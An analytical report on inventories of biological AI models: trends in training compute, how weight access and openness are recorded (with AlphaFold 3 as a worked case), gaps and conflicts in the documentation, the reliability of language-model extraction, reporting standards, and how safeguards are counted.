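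The top-one rows have a built-in bias, although they look steadier. A model enters that list only if it used more compute than every earlier model, so compute on the list can only rise. If developers stopped setting records, the list would gain no new points and the fitted line would end while still sloping upwards. The top-four list has a weaker form of the same bias.

Epoch AI also varied the minimum number of models per segment. The estimated breaks stayed at May 2021 and May 2022 whether the minimum was three, five or eight, but the intervals narrowed sharply as the minimum rose. For language models, the range for the break ran from June 2019 to February 2024 with a minimum of three, and from February 2021 to August 2022 with a minimum of eight. Much of that narrowing is automatic, because the break has to fall near the middle of an 18-model list when each segment needs at least eight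 models.

### What missing models could do

Epoch AI reviewed the literature systematically only for models published since 2020, and included earlier models if they were already known to be significant. The estimated breaks in the trend are close to 2020, so this uneven coverage could have created the slowdown.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the largest known run grew from 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2018 to 10²² in 2021 and 10²³ in 2023. Growth would have slowed from a factor of 10 a year before 2021 to about 3.2 a year afterward. But if the compilers had overlooked a 2018 model that took 10²⁰ FLOP, the true early rate would be only about 4.6, and most of the slowdown would disappear. If they had instead overlooked large models from 2019, growth up to that year would look slower than it was, and a real slowdown around then could go unnoticed.

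Epoch AI replies that models trained with a lot of compute attract attention because they are expensive and tend to perform well, so it thinks it is unlikely to have missed any far above the trend line. This argument is persuasive for the early years, when a missing model would have had to be several times larger than any on the list to change the trend much.

The reply is weaker for recent years. More than half of the 361 models had no compute estimate, so this analysis effectively leaves out any large models among them. Companies may also keep their largest models private. NTI reports that Nabla and Isomorphic Labs, which use AI to design drugs, give outsiders no access to their latest models. If more developers have become secretive since 2021, public inventories would show a slowdown even if the field had kept growing at the same pace.

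### Newer models against the trend

Models released since then offer a test that does not depend on finding a breakpoint. xTrimoPGLM-100B held the record in mid-2023, at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Extending that figure by two and a half years at different rates gives these values for early 2026:

| Growth per year from mid-2023 | Expected record in early 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 8.7 times (2024 estimate) | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
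| 3.7 times (later estimate) | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 2.0 times (bottom of the later interval) | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Largest publicly documented run, Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |

The old growth rate clearly did not last, at least among publicly known models. If it had, it would have produced a model trained with about sixty times as much computing as Evo 2. A run that large would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars and be hard to keep secret.

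Evo 2 also falls below the slowest projection, partly because the starting point, xTrimoPGLM-100B, was far ahead of its rivals. A trend that starts from an outlier will look too flat. The largest version of ESM-2, from mid-2022, is a more typical starting point. It has 15 billion parameters, and training it on about a trillion tokens would have taken roughly 9 × 10²² FLOP. From then to early 2026, the record for training compute grew about 2.5-fold a year.

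The training compute of the fourth-largest model is a steadier measure of growth than that of the largest. In January 2024, Epoch AI knew of only one mainly biological model above 10²³ FLOP, so the fourth-largest was below that. Two years later, Evo 2, EDEN and ESM3 had all overtaken xTrimoPGLM-100B, which used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the fourth-largest model had used at least that much. Compute at fourth place therefore grew at least 2.4 times a year, well within the interval for language models.

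The records for compute and parameter count may have stopped rising. EDEN came out about a year after Evo 2 and used slightly less compute. *Large-scale multi-omic biosequence transformers for modeling protein–nucleic acid interactions*, published in February 2026, still gives Evo 2's 40 billion parameters as the largest size for any DNA model. One year without a new record is too short to show that growth has stopped. Too few compute figures are published for specialised models to make the same comparison.

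The supply of data may be one cause of the slowdown. Between 2022 and 2023, according to Epoch AI, the number of DNA sequences in GenBank grew by 31%, environmental proteins in MGnify by 20% and measured structures in the Protein Data Bank by 6.5%. At those rates, the collections double in about two and a half, four and eleven years, respectively. Developers can increase their training data faster than that only while they still have unused sequences. If data grows by 20% a year and compute grows 3.7-fold, model size multiplied by the number of passes through the data has to grow about threefold a year, and repeated passes bring diminishing gains.

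## Recording who can download the weights

A biological AI model that anyone can download can pose very different problems for a regulator than one of the same size and age that only its developer can run. An inventory can record this difference, but the word "open" doesn't reliably indicate it, because developers use the word for several things that they can share or withhold separately.

### What "open" can mean

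Epoch AI uses seven access tags in its 2026 database, and one model can have several of them. Six describe something that a developer offers:

| What the developer offers | What an outsider can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model on their own computers and retrain it | ESM-2 |
| Inference code | Run the model, but only after obtaining the weights | AlphaFold 3 |
| Training code | Repeat or adapt the training, given data and enough chips | Evo 2, which also has open weights |
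| Training data | Inspect what the model learned from, or train another model on it | DNABERT, whose data is the public human genome |
| API access | Send queries from a program to a model on the developer's computers | The largest ESM3, at its launch in 2024 |
| Web interface | Enter a query in a browser | AlphaFold 3, through the AlphaFold Server website |

The remaining tag, "unreleased", is for models that the public cannot use at all. It fits some cases badly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AlphaProteo, a protein design model that Google DeepMind restricts to select researchers. Calling it unreleased would hide that some outsiders use it.

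Versions of a model that share a name can also differ in access. When EvolutionaryScale launched ESM3, it released the weights of only the smallest version and kept those of the larger versions on its own computers. An inventory with a single entry for ESM3 could label it both "open weights" and "API access", but users would not know which label applied to which version.

Epoch AI's 2025 dataset has separate values for weights that anyone may use freely, weights with restrictions on use, and weights for non-commercial use only, whereas the 2026 database has one tag for all three. These licence distinctions matter to a drug company, which has to comply with a non-commercial licence. They matter less for deliberate misuse, because a licence does not physically stop anyone who has the file from using it.

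### How access to AlphaFold 3 changed

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. At first, outsiders could use it only through the AlphaFold Server website. The companies released the code and weights for academic use on 11 November 2024, according to a note in Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules*.

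Descriptions of that release differ. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, repeated a news headline calling the model "now open source", but added that users could not use it commercially and had to apply for the weights. Open-source licences, in the usual software sense, allow commercial use. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reported that the GitHub release included both the code and the weights. The repository contains the code, but users must request the weights through a form.

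Records can also go out of date. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) is a small collection of developers' statements about misuse, with fields for how people reach each model. Its entry for AlphaFold 3, last updated in July 2025, lists only a secure server that requires users to log in. The weights had become available to academics on request eight months earlier. The entry could have recorded both routes, because the collection allows more than one value per entry and has a value for models that people run on their own machines.

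### Why the weights matter most

When people use a model through an API, every query passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can keep logs, block certain requests, close accounts and ask users to identify themselves. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends tiers of access based on a tool's risk and the kind of access a user would get. It argues that an API with appropriate oversight can make a tool available to more people. But a developer who keeps no logs will know little more about an API's users than about people who download a file.

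Someone with the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge, remove any filter around it and train it further. That training can restore abilities the developer tried to leave out, although Maiwald and colleagues found that this takes more computing for larger models.

Releasing weights is also irreversible. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of open-weight language models, quotes an earlier warning that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback" once the public can download them. Zakaria makes the same point about biological tools. A developer can switch off an API, but deleting the official weights file only stops new downloads from that page and doesn't affect existing copies.

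There are still good reasons to release weights. The warning that O'Brien and colleagues quote comes with an acknowledgement that open weights let researchers around the world, most of whom could not afford to build such models themselves, improve them and fix their flaws. The dozens of models built on ESM-2 exist because Meta released its weights.

Releasing inference code alone has much less effect, since the code makes no useful predictions without the weights. If a small model's training code and data are both public, withholding its weights achieves little, because others can retrain it. At 30% utilisation, a single A100 chip could repeat a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP, about the scale of DNABERT's, in 12 days. The same chip would need about 750 years to repeat Evo 2's run of 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

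Google DeepMind chose something between an API and an open release for AlphaFold 3. Its request form limits the weights to people at universities, government bodies and other non-commercial organisations, at Google's discretion. Recipients may not share the file outside their organisation. Each file contains an identifier specific to the request, and Google may keep records of who downloaded it. This could help the company trace a leaked copy but would not stop anyone from running it.

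### Figures that seem to disagree

Published figures on the openness of biological AI models range from less than a quarter to nearly all:

| Source | Models covered | What the source reports |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Nearly 100 sequence models | The "vast majority" have freely downloadable code and weights |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1,196 models | Open weights: about 23% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1,196 models | Open inference code: about 58% |
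| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1,196 models | Open training code: about 28% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1,196 models | Open training data: about 46% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1,196 models | Available only through an API: 3.8% |
| Global Risk Index, 2025 | 57 advanced tools | At least one open-source component: 82.5% |
| Global Risk Index, 2025 | 13 tools of highest concern | Fully open source: 61.5% |

Maiwald and colleagues also describe specialised biological models as "typically released as open-weight models", which is hard to square with 23%.

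Part of the difference comes from how the samples were collected. The 2024 search favoured open models because Epoch AI relied heavily on Hugging Face and on benchmarks, and benchmark organisers can most easily test models they can download. The 2026 pipeline also picked up hundreds of obscure papers describing models that their developers may never have prepared for other people to use.

The 2026 database also includes systems that are unlikely to have open weights. Most frontier LLMs are closed, but the database contains only about 22 of them, and excluding them would raise the share of systems with open weights from 23% to about 23.4% at most. Agents may matter more, because an agent that sends its questions to GPT-4 has no weights of its own to release. A user could measure their effect by filtering them out.

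The Global Risk Index covers a far smaller and more selective group. RAND reports that 13 of the 57 tools received a "Red" rating, so the 61.5% figure represents 8 of those 13. Judging one tool differently would have moved the figure by almost 8 percentage points. Manlangit and colleagues point out that the index does not disclose its finalists, so nobody outside the team can recheck the eight.

How the team chose the 13 tools also affects the result. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the high rating reflects both dangerous capabilities and accessibility, so an open tool was more likely to be included than an equally capable closed one. The 61.5% still usefully describes the tools the team considered most urgent, but it is not evidence that developers are more likely to release more dangerous tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports no correlation in the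 index between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility.

Differing definitions explain more of the gap. A tool with public code and private weights could count towards the 82.5%, which requires only one open component. The nearest equivalent in Epoch AI's data is at least 58%, since every model with open inference code has at least one open component. Adding the models that share only weights, data or training code would raise that figure, so the two inventories may not disagree much.

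### What a blank about weights means

The largest problem with the 23% is probably that it depends on what the papers state about access. Epoch AI instructed the language model that read the papers to apply an access tag only if it could quote a supporting passage, and otherwise to leave the field blank. It could use "unreleased" only if the paper explicitly described the biological model that way.

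This rule prevents guesses, but it misses a common way of releasing a model. Many papers end with a sentence such as "Code is available on GitHub". The weights may be in the same repository or linked from it, but Epoch AI's pipeline read only the paper, so the entry would record open code and nothing about weights. At least 35% of the database, or about 420 models, has open inference code but no record of open weights. Some of those developers kept their weights private, while others probably released them without mentioning it in the paper.

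For this reason, 23% is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate. It could still be too high, because a developer might promise to release weights "upon publication" and never do so, or a link might have stopped working. But the true share would be below 23% only if these cases outnumbered the unmentioned releases, which seems unlikely.

A modest manual check would give a much better estimate. Suppose that every model with open weights also has open inference code, so that exactly 35% of the database has code but no recorded weights. A researcher picks 100 of these models at random, visits their repositories and finds downloadable weights for 40. The estimate for the whole database is then:

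23% + (0.40 × 35%) = 37%

With a sample of 100, the margin of error would be about 3 points either way. The numbers are invented. A full check would also sample the models with neither code nor weights on record, and test some of the 23% to find broken links and unkept promises.

Epoch AI's published instructions contain only one tag for code, "Open source", defined as public training code, so it is unclear from them how Epoch AI arrived at separate figures for inference code and training code. The share for open data is also ambiguous. If a laboratory fine-tunes ESM-2 on 5,000 enzymes and publishes them, the tag could refer to those enzymes alone and not to the data ESM-2 was originally trained on.

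### The 24% in the 2025 documentation

Epoch AI prints "24%" next to the model accessibility field in the documentation of its 2025 dataset. This is the share of models with any value in that field: 87 of the 368 have one, and the other 281 are blank. It could easily be mistaken for the share with open weights, especially since it is so close to the 23% from 2026. The value can be "API access", "Unreleased" or one of three kinds of open weights, and the documentation does not break the 87 down. The recorded share of open weights could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to 24% of the dataset.

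The "Training code accessibility" field is filled in for 62 models (17%), but Epoch AI's definition of it explains what it means for weights to be unrestricted, non-commercial or available only through an API. That explanation probably belongs with the model accessibility field, whose own definition is also about weights. Epoch AI doesn't define training-code access anywhere, so a reader who takes the table literally could mistake the 17% for a second figure about weights.

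### Checking access directly

A compiler can settle most of these questions by looking for the files instead of relying on the paper. A good check would have six steps:

1. Find the official source, starting from the paper and the developer's website. Other people often upload copies, so note who controls the page.
2. Read the licence for the weights separately from the licence for the code.
3. Download the weights from an ordinary account, without asking the developer for help.
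4. Compare the size of the file with the number of parameters. At 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 650 million parameters needs about 1.3 gigabytes. A file of a few hundred bytes is probably a placeholder.
5. Load the model and run one of the developer's own examples.
6. Record the version, the date and the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents. Repeat the check later. If the checksum has changed, so has the file.

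The download test matters because even an official page can be misleading. In September 2025, the *OpenFold3* page on Hugging Face was labelled with the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. But the text below the label described a test version available only to collaborators, who had to request access and wait for approval. A program that collected licence labels would have recorded the model as open.

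At 15 minutes a model, checking Epoch AI's 1,196 entries by hand would take about 300 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work. A program could do the routine checks, such as whether links still work and whether files are about the right size. People could then concentrate on notable models, models that predict pathogen properties, and models whose access seems to have changed.

The inventory should have one field for whether the public can download the weights now and another for whether it ever could, because nobody can recall a released file. Suppose a developer posts a model in March and removes it in June. An inventory that records only the current status would list the model as closed from June, although anyone who downloaded it before then could still have it and pass it on.

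### The check applied to AlphaFold 3

For AlphaFold 3, the check starts at the official GitHub repository, where Google DeepMind hosts the inference code and directs users to the request form for the weights. The code has a Creative Commons non-commercial licence, while the weights have separate terms that also forbid using the model's predictions to train a similar structure predictor.

A compiler needs Google's approval to carry out the download test. One at a university could apply and expect an answer in two or three working days, but one at a commercial company would not be eligible. Monash University's *AlphaFold 3* page offers some independent evidence that the restriction still applied in August 2026. The university installed the program on its computing cluster but did not supply the weights, so each researcher had to request their own. Monash does supply AlphaFold 3's reference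 datasets, but a compiler should not record these as open training data, because the program searches them when it makes a prediction.

The resulting entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|
| Weights | On request, for non-commercial organisations only |
| Official public download, now or earlier | None found |
| Inference code | Public, with a non-commercial licence |
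| Training code | None in the official repository |
| Web interface | Yes, for non-commercial use, with a more limited choice of small molecules |
| Last known change | 11 November 2024, from website only to weights on request |
| Latest dated evidence | August 2026, Monash University |
| Download tested | No, because it requires an approved request |

Neither of Epoch AI's schemes has a value for the first row. "Open weights (non-commercial)" in the 2025 dataset comes closest, but Epoch AI reserves it for weights the public can download. Recording only the website would repeat the mistake in the July 2025 entry. Adding a value for "weights on request" would solve the problem and let a regulator find the developers who already keep a list of everyone who has their model.

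## Missing and conflicting documentation

Weight access is one of several fields that are blank for most models in Epoch AI's 2025 dataset. A field's fill rate is the share of entries that hold a value for it. In June 2025 Epoch AI published fill rates for all 368 models, including these:

| Field | Entries with a value | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|
| Developing organisation | 359 | 98% |
| Training dataset size | 273 | 74% |
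| Number of citations | 209 | 57% |
| Number of parameters | 157 | 43% |
| Training compute | 147 | 40% |
| Names of training datasets | 121 | 33% |
| Training time | 80 | 22% |

The citation counts suggest that developers are only partly responsible for the low figures. Epoch AI takes these counts from public search engines, so developers can't hide them. All but one of the entries have a literature reference, yet 159 have no citation count. Most of those counts are probably missing because nobody looked them up, and the same may be true of many blanks in other fields.

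Epoch AI's 2026 database lists organisations and countries for about 72% of its models (865 of 1,196). This share is lower than in the older dataset, but the drop doesn't show that developers have become more secretive, because almost every paper gives its authors' affiliations. Epoch AI links models to organisations through their papers and acknowledges that this misses some institutions. The share of models with information about training datasets rose from 33% to 84%, probably because a language model searched every paper for it, whereas people had filled in the older dataset by hand. How complete a field is therefore depends on the compiler's methods as well as on what developers disclose.

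### Four meanings of a blank

A blank can mean at least four things, and each calls for a different response:

| Meaning | Example | What a regulator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | The base model of a model trained from scratch | Nothing |
| Not disclosed | A company trained on its own data and won't describe it | Ask the developer, or require an answer |
| Not yet looked up | A public citation count that nobody has entered | Pay for more of the compiler's time |
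| Searched for but not found | The paper has no training time | Check the code repository, then ask the developer |

If all four share one symbol, nobody can work out how open developers are. Suppose that 40 of 100 entries have a value in some field. Of the 60 blanks, 20 are not applicable, 15 are not yet looked up, 15 are searched for but not found, and 10 are not disclosed. A user sees a fill rate of 40%. But compilers looked for the information on 65 models to which the field applies, and found it for 40 of them, or 62%. (These numbers are invented.)

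For example, only 16 of the 368 models have a value for fine-tuning compute, a fill rate of 4%. But the field applies only to fine-tuned models, and only 60 entries name a base model. If all 16 are among those 60, the fill rate for those 60 is 27%.

Biologists already have a better system for recording what is missing from their own data. INSDC's *Missing Value Reporting*, which sets the rules for GenBank and its European and Japanese partners, has separate terms for information that is not applicable, not collected, not provided, or under restricted access. BioSamples, a European database of biological samples, explains in its *Value Reporting Recommendations* that the distinction is useful because information a laboratory did not provide may arrive later, while information nobody collected will always be missing.

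An inventory could borrow these terms, but they would not be enough. Laboratories that submit data to GenBank know why a value is missing, whereas a compiler reading someone else's paper usually can't tell whether the developers never measured how efficiently their chips ran or measured it and didn't report it. The compiler can still record "not yet checked" or "checked and not found", with the date and the sources checked.

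Epoch AI's instructions for the 2026 database are inconsistent about how to record missing values. The main prompt tells the language model to leave them empty and never write "N/A". A second prompt, for safeguards, requires "N/A" both when the model cannot find an author list and when a question does not apply. The safeguards field itself works better because its value "None described" distinguishes a paper in which the model found no safeguards from one that nobody has examined.

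### Why the gaps bias the results

Some kinds of model are much better documented than others, so the blanks in an inventory are not spread at random and the remaining entries are not a fair sample. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined models on Hugging Face and found that those with information about a paper and datasets tended to have better documentation overall. Compilers add to the imbalance when they research famous models first.

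Suppose an inventory holds 10 large models, each trained with 10²³ FLOP, and 90 small ones, each trained with 10²⁰ FLOP. Compilers find compute figures for 9 of the large models and 31 of the small ones, the same 40% fill rate as in Epoch AI's dataset. Large models make up 10% of the inventory but 22.5% of the entries with a compute figure. The average of the known figures is about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice the true average of 1.0 × 10²² FLOP.

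If Epoch AI is right that it has probably missed no models far above the trend, its dataset is biased toward large models. It is good for studying the largest models, but an average of its compute figures will be too high for the field as a whole. If companies keep their largest training runs secret, the average could instead be too low.

For a yes-or-no field, how blanks skew the results depends on what developers tend to mention. Developers who release their code usually mention it, so most blanks about code probably mean "no". Dropping those blanks would make the share of models with public code look too high. Counting every blank as "no" can make a share look too low, as it probably does for models with downloadable weights.

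### Setting limits on an unknown share

A user can avoid guessing what the blanks mean by calculating the lowest and highest possible answers. If a fraction *y* of entries say yes and a fraction *n* say no, the true share of yes must lie between:

*y* and 1 − *n*

The lower limit treats every blank as a no, and the upper limit treats every blank as a yes.

Take the share of models in the 2026 database that organisations from more than one country built together. Epoch AI reports 249 such models among the 865 with organisation data, or about 29%. Across all 1,196 models, the figures are:

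- Yes: 249 models, or 20.8%
- No: 616 models, or 51.5%
- Unknown: 331 models, or 27.7%

The true share therefore lies between 20.8% and 48.5%. Epoch AI's 29% is correct for the whole database only if the unknown models resemble the known ones. A weaker assumption still narrows the range. For example, if between 15% and 45% of the unknown models are international, the overall share is between 25% and 33%.

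These limits hold only if the recorded answers are right, and some of the "no" answers are doubtful. Epoch AI records the country of an organisation's headquarters, but the researchers may work elsewhere. Epoch AI may also have missed an affiliation, such as a German institute on a paper it linked to an American university. Some of the 616 models could therefore be international, and the true share could be above 48.5%.

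An inventory should record "no" explicitly, because each confirmed "no" narrows the range as much as a confirmed "yes" does. If a field allows only "yes" or a blank, *n* is zero and the upper limit is always 100%.

### When sources disagree

A filled field can also mislead, because two sources may give different values and the inventory shows only one. In a footnote to its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI corrected the publication date of the first AlphaFold from 18 November 2019 to 15 January 2020, and that of AlphaFold 2 from 30 November 2020, the day the CASP results came out, to 15 July 2021. Both new dates are when *Nature* published the papers.

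Either date for AlphaFold 2 fits the definition in the 2025 documentation, which allows the date of publication, announcement or release. But the choice affects estimates of growth. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that compute was growing 8.7-fold a year. At that rate, expected compute rises almost fourfold in the seven and a half months between the two dates, so changing the date shifts AlphaFold 2 relative to the trend about as much as a fourfold error in its compute estimate would.

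Some dates are also less exact than they look. If Epoch AI knows only the month, it enters the 15th, and if it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. *Nature* published both AlphaFold papers on the 15th, but a user can't tell those dates from placeholders without checking the papers. A separate field for each date's precision would solve this.

Preprints and journal articles can disagree because the work continues between them, as it did for xTrimoPGLM-100B. The journal article is usually more complete, but if developers retrain a model for it and leave the old weights online, the preprint describes the model that people can download. A compiler should therefore record which version of the paper each value comes from. The conflict over DNABERT's number of parameters was easier to resolve because Epoch AI's notes included the number it had used in the calculation.

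Epoch AI's own totals also conflict. Epoch AI says its analysis of the slowdown used a dataset of 361 models with 163 compute estimates. Its June 2025 documentation lists 368 models but only 147 estimates, 16 fewer. The documentation also lists an estimation method for 159 models, so at least 12 have a method but no compute figure. Epoch AI may have withdrawn some estimates, since it has a label for values it knows to be wrong and plans to correct, or it may have counted the estimates differently. Epoch AI updates the downloadable file daily, so a user would need saved copies from both dates to find the cause.

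### Errors from language-model extraction

Language models can fill in thousands of fields quickly, but they are known to make errors when information is missing. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a review of research up to 2024, describes models that invented plausible details when a paper did not contain them, including the number of people in a trial. Newer models seem to make fewer errors of this kind. In 2026, *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3 on orthopaedic research and found that most faulty answers were partly correct but left out minor details.

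In the orthopaedic test, the language models also sometimes attached a surgical technique to the wrong operation, confusing a patient's first surgery with a later repair. A similar error could easily occur with biological AI models. A paper about a fine-tuned protein model might give parameter counts for the base model, the new model and several competing models, and a language model could copy one of these counts correctly but assign it to the wrong model.

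Epoch AI mainly guards against errors by asking the language model for exact quotations to support most values. For categories, the model has to give the quotations first, then its reasoning, then the answer, which makes it less likely to choose an answer and look for support afterwards. A program can search the paper for each quotation and flag any that do not appear. This easily catches invented quotations, but not misreadings of genuine ones.

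Misreadings by AI tools can be common. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested three tools on 102 articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. The tools extracted text accurately, but when they judged whether an article discussed the term substantially or only in passing, they matched the benchmark for 35%, 36% and 67% of the articles. Epoch AI uses a language model for similar judgements, such as whether developers "substantially" fine-tuned a model. Weather research differs greatly from protein design, so the exact rates may not carry over.

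The rule against guessing also prevents the language model from making up values, but it leaves more fields blank. For example, a paper may describe every layer of a model without giving the total number of parameters. The language model must leave the total blank, even though a person could calculate it. As with compute, Epoch AI has the language model save the relevant passages for a person to use later.

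Epoch AI also limited the language model's task by finding the papers first and supplying them as files, which was less risky than asking the model to find its own sources. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports that when several models searched for papers on their own, Qwen3.7-Plus invented 27 of the 60 papers it cited and GLM-5.2 invented 20 of 69.

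Epoch AI's manual check of reported safeguards removes false positives but can't find safeguards that the language model missed. About 38 entries record a safeguard. If the language model missed one in 1% of the other 1,158, the true count of entries with safeguards would be about 50.

Epoch AI's write-up gives no error rate for the 1,124 entries that relied on AI annotation. Epoch AI could get a first estimate by counting how many values its researchers changed when they reviewed the 72 notable models. The papers on those models may be unusually clear or complicated, so a random sample would be better. If a researcher checked one field in 200 random entries and found 10 errors, the error rate for that field would probably be between 3% and 9%.

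A second language model could help people choose which entries to check by showing where the two models disagree, though it would not reveal errors that both models make. In the orthopaedic test, at least one of the two models was right for over 90% of the fields in the easier groups, and for about 84% in the harder ones. Those figures overstate the accuracy a user would get, because the user doesn't know which model to believe when they disagree.

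### Getting developers to document more

Better extraction can't recover information that developers never published. The most familiar remedy is the model card, a short standard document that describes a model, its intended uses and its performance. Hugging Face encourages developers to publish one with each model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that cards mostly cover model details, training data and intended use, and contain much less about limitations and evaluation. Cards are therefore more useful for filling in an inventory's technical fields than for judging risk.

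The standard template is partly responsible because it has a section on ethical considerations but, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out, no dedicated place for safety evaluations or risk assessments. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a separate standard for reporting evaluations. Even a complete template does not guarantee useful answers. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* found that basic identifying fields were almost always present on Hugging Face, while model-card fields had the largest gaps. It also warns that a filled-in field may not contain good documentation.

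Biology has its own reporting standard, called DOME, which covers data, optimization, model and evaluation. More than 50 experts developed it through ELIXIR, a European network for biological data. *DOME Registry* (Attafi, Clementel and colleagues, 2024) describes a public database of completed DOME reports. Each report's score is the number of valid answers divided by the number of questions. But the registry treats "No" the same as an empty field, so developers who admit they did not do something score no better than those who skip the question.

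DOME also leaves out much of what an inventory needs. It covers supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answers for training, so it doesn't fit the initial training of protein language models. Its questions cover where the data came from, how the model was trained and whether the software is available, but apparently not training compute or potential misuse. An extra module for biological AI models could cover both.

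*Integrating Machine Learning Standards in Disseminating Machine Learning Research* (Edmunds, Nogoy and colleagues, 2026) describes how two journals built DOME into their review process. Authors complete a report, the journal's curators check it, and reviewers read it alongside the paper. The report becomes public after review. When the paper was written, 55 submissions had gone through the process, and the 53 from the journal *GigaScience* made up 19% of the DOME registry.

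That puts the whole registry at about 280 entries. PubMed, the main index of medical research, added 43,931 articles that mention machine learning in 2024. Many of those fall outside DOME's scope, but the gap is so large that voluntary use must be rare. AIMe, a rival registry for biomedical AI, had only 35 entries when Attafi and colleagues wrote.

The journals also surveyed the teams behind 54 studies, and 13 replied. None of the 13 had known about such standards before, and all were positive or neutral about the experience. The 41 that did not reply may have felt differently. By the method of limits above, the share of teams that already knew of such standards could be anywhere from 0% to 76%. Edmunds and colleagues work, or used to work, for the publisher, so they have an interest in the scheme's success.

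Authors needed about an hour on average to fill in the form. The registry's curators estimate that a typical entry takes one to three hours, though AlphaFold 2 took about eight. At the typical rate, a central team would need roughly 1,200 to 3,600 hours to document the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database. If developers documented their own models, each group would spend about an hour per model and would already know the answers.

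Evidence on how fully developers report is easier to find in neighbouring fields. *AGENT-O* (2026) scored 279 papers on healthcare AI agents and, unlike most inventories, excluded questions that did not apply. Reporting was incomplete in 26% of the relevant papers for evaluation, 78% for the origin of data and the details needed to reproduce the work, and 83% for governance and safety. Most of these papers gave partial information rather than none, so a yes-or-no field would have misrepresented them.

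Journals can fill these gaps most directly, because they can refuse to publish a paper until its authors supply the missing information. *GigaScience* rejects submissions that have no prospect of making their data, models and code public. A biosecurity inventory should not copy that rule, since developers may have good reasons to restrict a dangerous model. A journal could instead require only that authors state whether the weights are public.

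Automation could make such requirements easier to meet. *DOME Copilot* uses a language model to draft DOME reports from manuscripts. In April 2026, the publisher of *Science* announced a six-month pilot to generate a different reporting checklist automatically, according to UKSG's *AAAS expands DataSeer partnership to automate research reporting for Science* (2026). A program that reads only the manuscript can't supply facts the authors left out, but if it runs before publication, it can point out the gaps while the authors still have their training records.

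Funders could ask for documentation even earlier, including for models that never appear in a journal. So far, much of what they offer is advice. Edmunds and colleagues mention best practices from Bridge2AI, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health, but describe no penalty for ignoring them. A funder could make the final grant payment depend on publishing a short record of the model's data, size, chips and training time.

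Inventories also need to record how their entries change. Epoch AI's 2026 database already has a field for how much human review each model received, and dates its citation counts to 2 February 2026. A fully versioned record would also give the source and date of every value and keep the old value after a correction. For AlphaFold 2, it would list the CASP results on 30 November 2020 and the *Nature* paper on 15 July 2021 as separate events, and note when Epoch AI switched from one date to the other.

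## Judging risk from a list: safeguards and misuse potential

A regulator who searches Epoch AI's 2026 database for signs of danger will probably start with safeguards. Epoch AI recorded safeguards for only 3.2% of the 1,196 models in it. That figure may overstate the risk, because many of the models may not need safeguards. It also depends on what Epoch AI counted as a safeguard.

### What counts as a safeguard

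Epoch AI told the language model that read the papers to look for concrete actions, and described four types:

| Type | What counts | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Training data curation | Removing data on dangerous pathogens for safety reasons | Removing duplicates or poor-quality sequences |
| Pre-release evaluation | Testing whether the model can produce dangerous outputs | Ordinary accuracy tests |
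| Pre-release risk assessment | Formal threat modelling, or consulting experts before deciding to release | A statement that the benefits outweigh the risks |
| Post-training safety techniques | Training the model to refuse some requests, or screening its inputs and outputs | A general claim to have taken safety measures |

Epoch AI records separately whether a paper's authors acknowledged that their work could be misused, and the answer does not affect the safeguards field. If authors write that they recognise the danger but believe open release does more good, it records the acknowledgement and enters "None described" for safeguards.

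Under Epoch AI's rules, a promised safeguard is only an intention and does not count either. For example, *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence-structure co-design* (2026), a paper on designing biological molecules, includes a commitment that any released code will come with a warning telling users to get expert review and biosafety screening before any experiment.

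Other compilers use broader criteria. Shiying. H and ptnhean count a statement acknowledging the risk of misuse as a "biosecurity action". They credit the developers of AlphaFold 3 with four actions: making such a statement, involving experts in the risk assessment, testing for potential misuse, and consulting the wider community. Epoch AI's rules would exclude the statement, include the tests, and include the consultations only if they were part of a formal assessment before release. Two inventories could therefore report very different shares of the same models as having safeguards.

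The four types of safeguard in Epoch AI's instructions also leave out restrictions on who can use a model, even though Epoch AI names these restrictions as a safeguard and reports figures for them. The language model could easily have missed a protein model whose only safeguard is that its developer vets users.

### The 2026 results

According to Epoch AI, 3.2% of the models have safeguards, 2.5% have a documented risk assessment and 2.3% report tests for dangerous capabilities. It reports these figures separately, although its instructions list risk assessments and capability tests as types of safeguard. Frontier LLMs account for much of each figure. Safeguards exist for 95% of frontier LLMs, compared with 1.4% of the other models.

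Epoch AI published percentages rather than counts, but the percentages are precise enough to work most of the counts out:

- **All models with safeguards:** 38 is the only whole number that rounds to 3.2% of 1,196.
- **Frontier LLMs with safeguards:** 95% of them filter inputs or outputs while the model is in use, and 62% restrict access. These figures fit 20 and 13 out of 21. No whole number out of 20 or 22 gives 62%.
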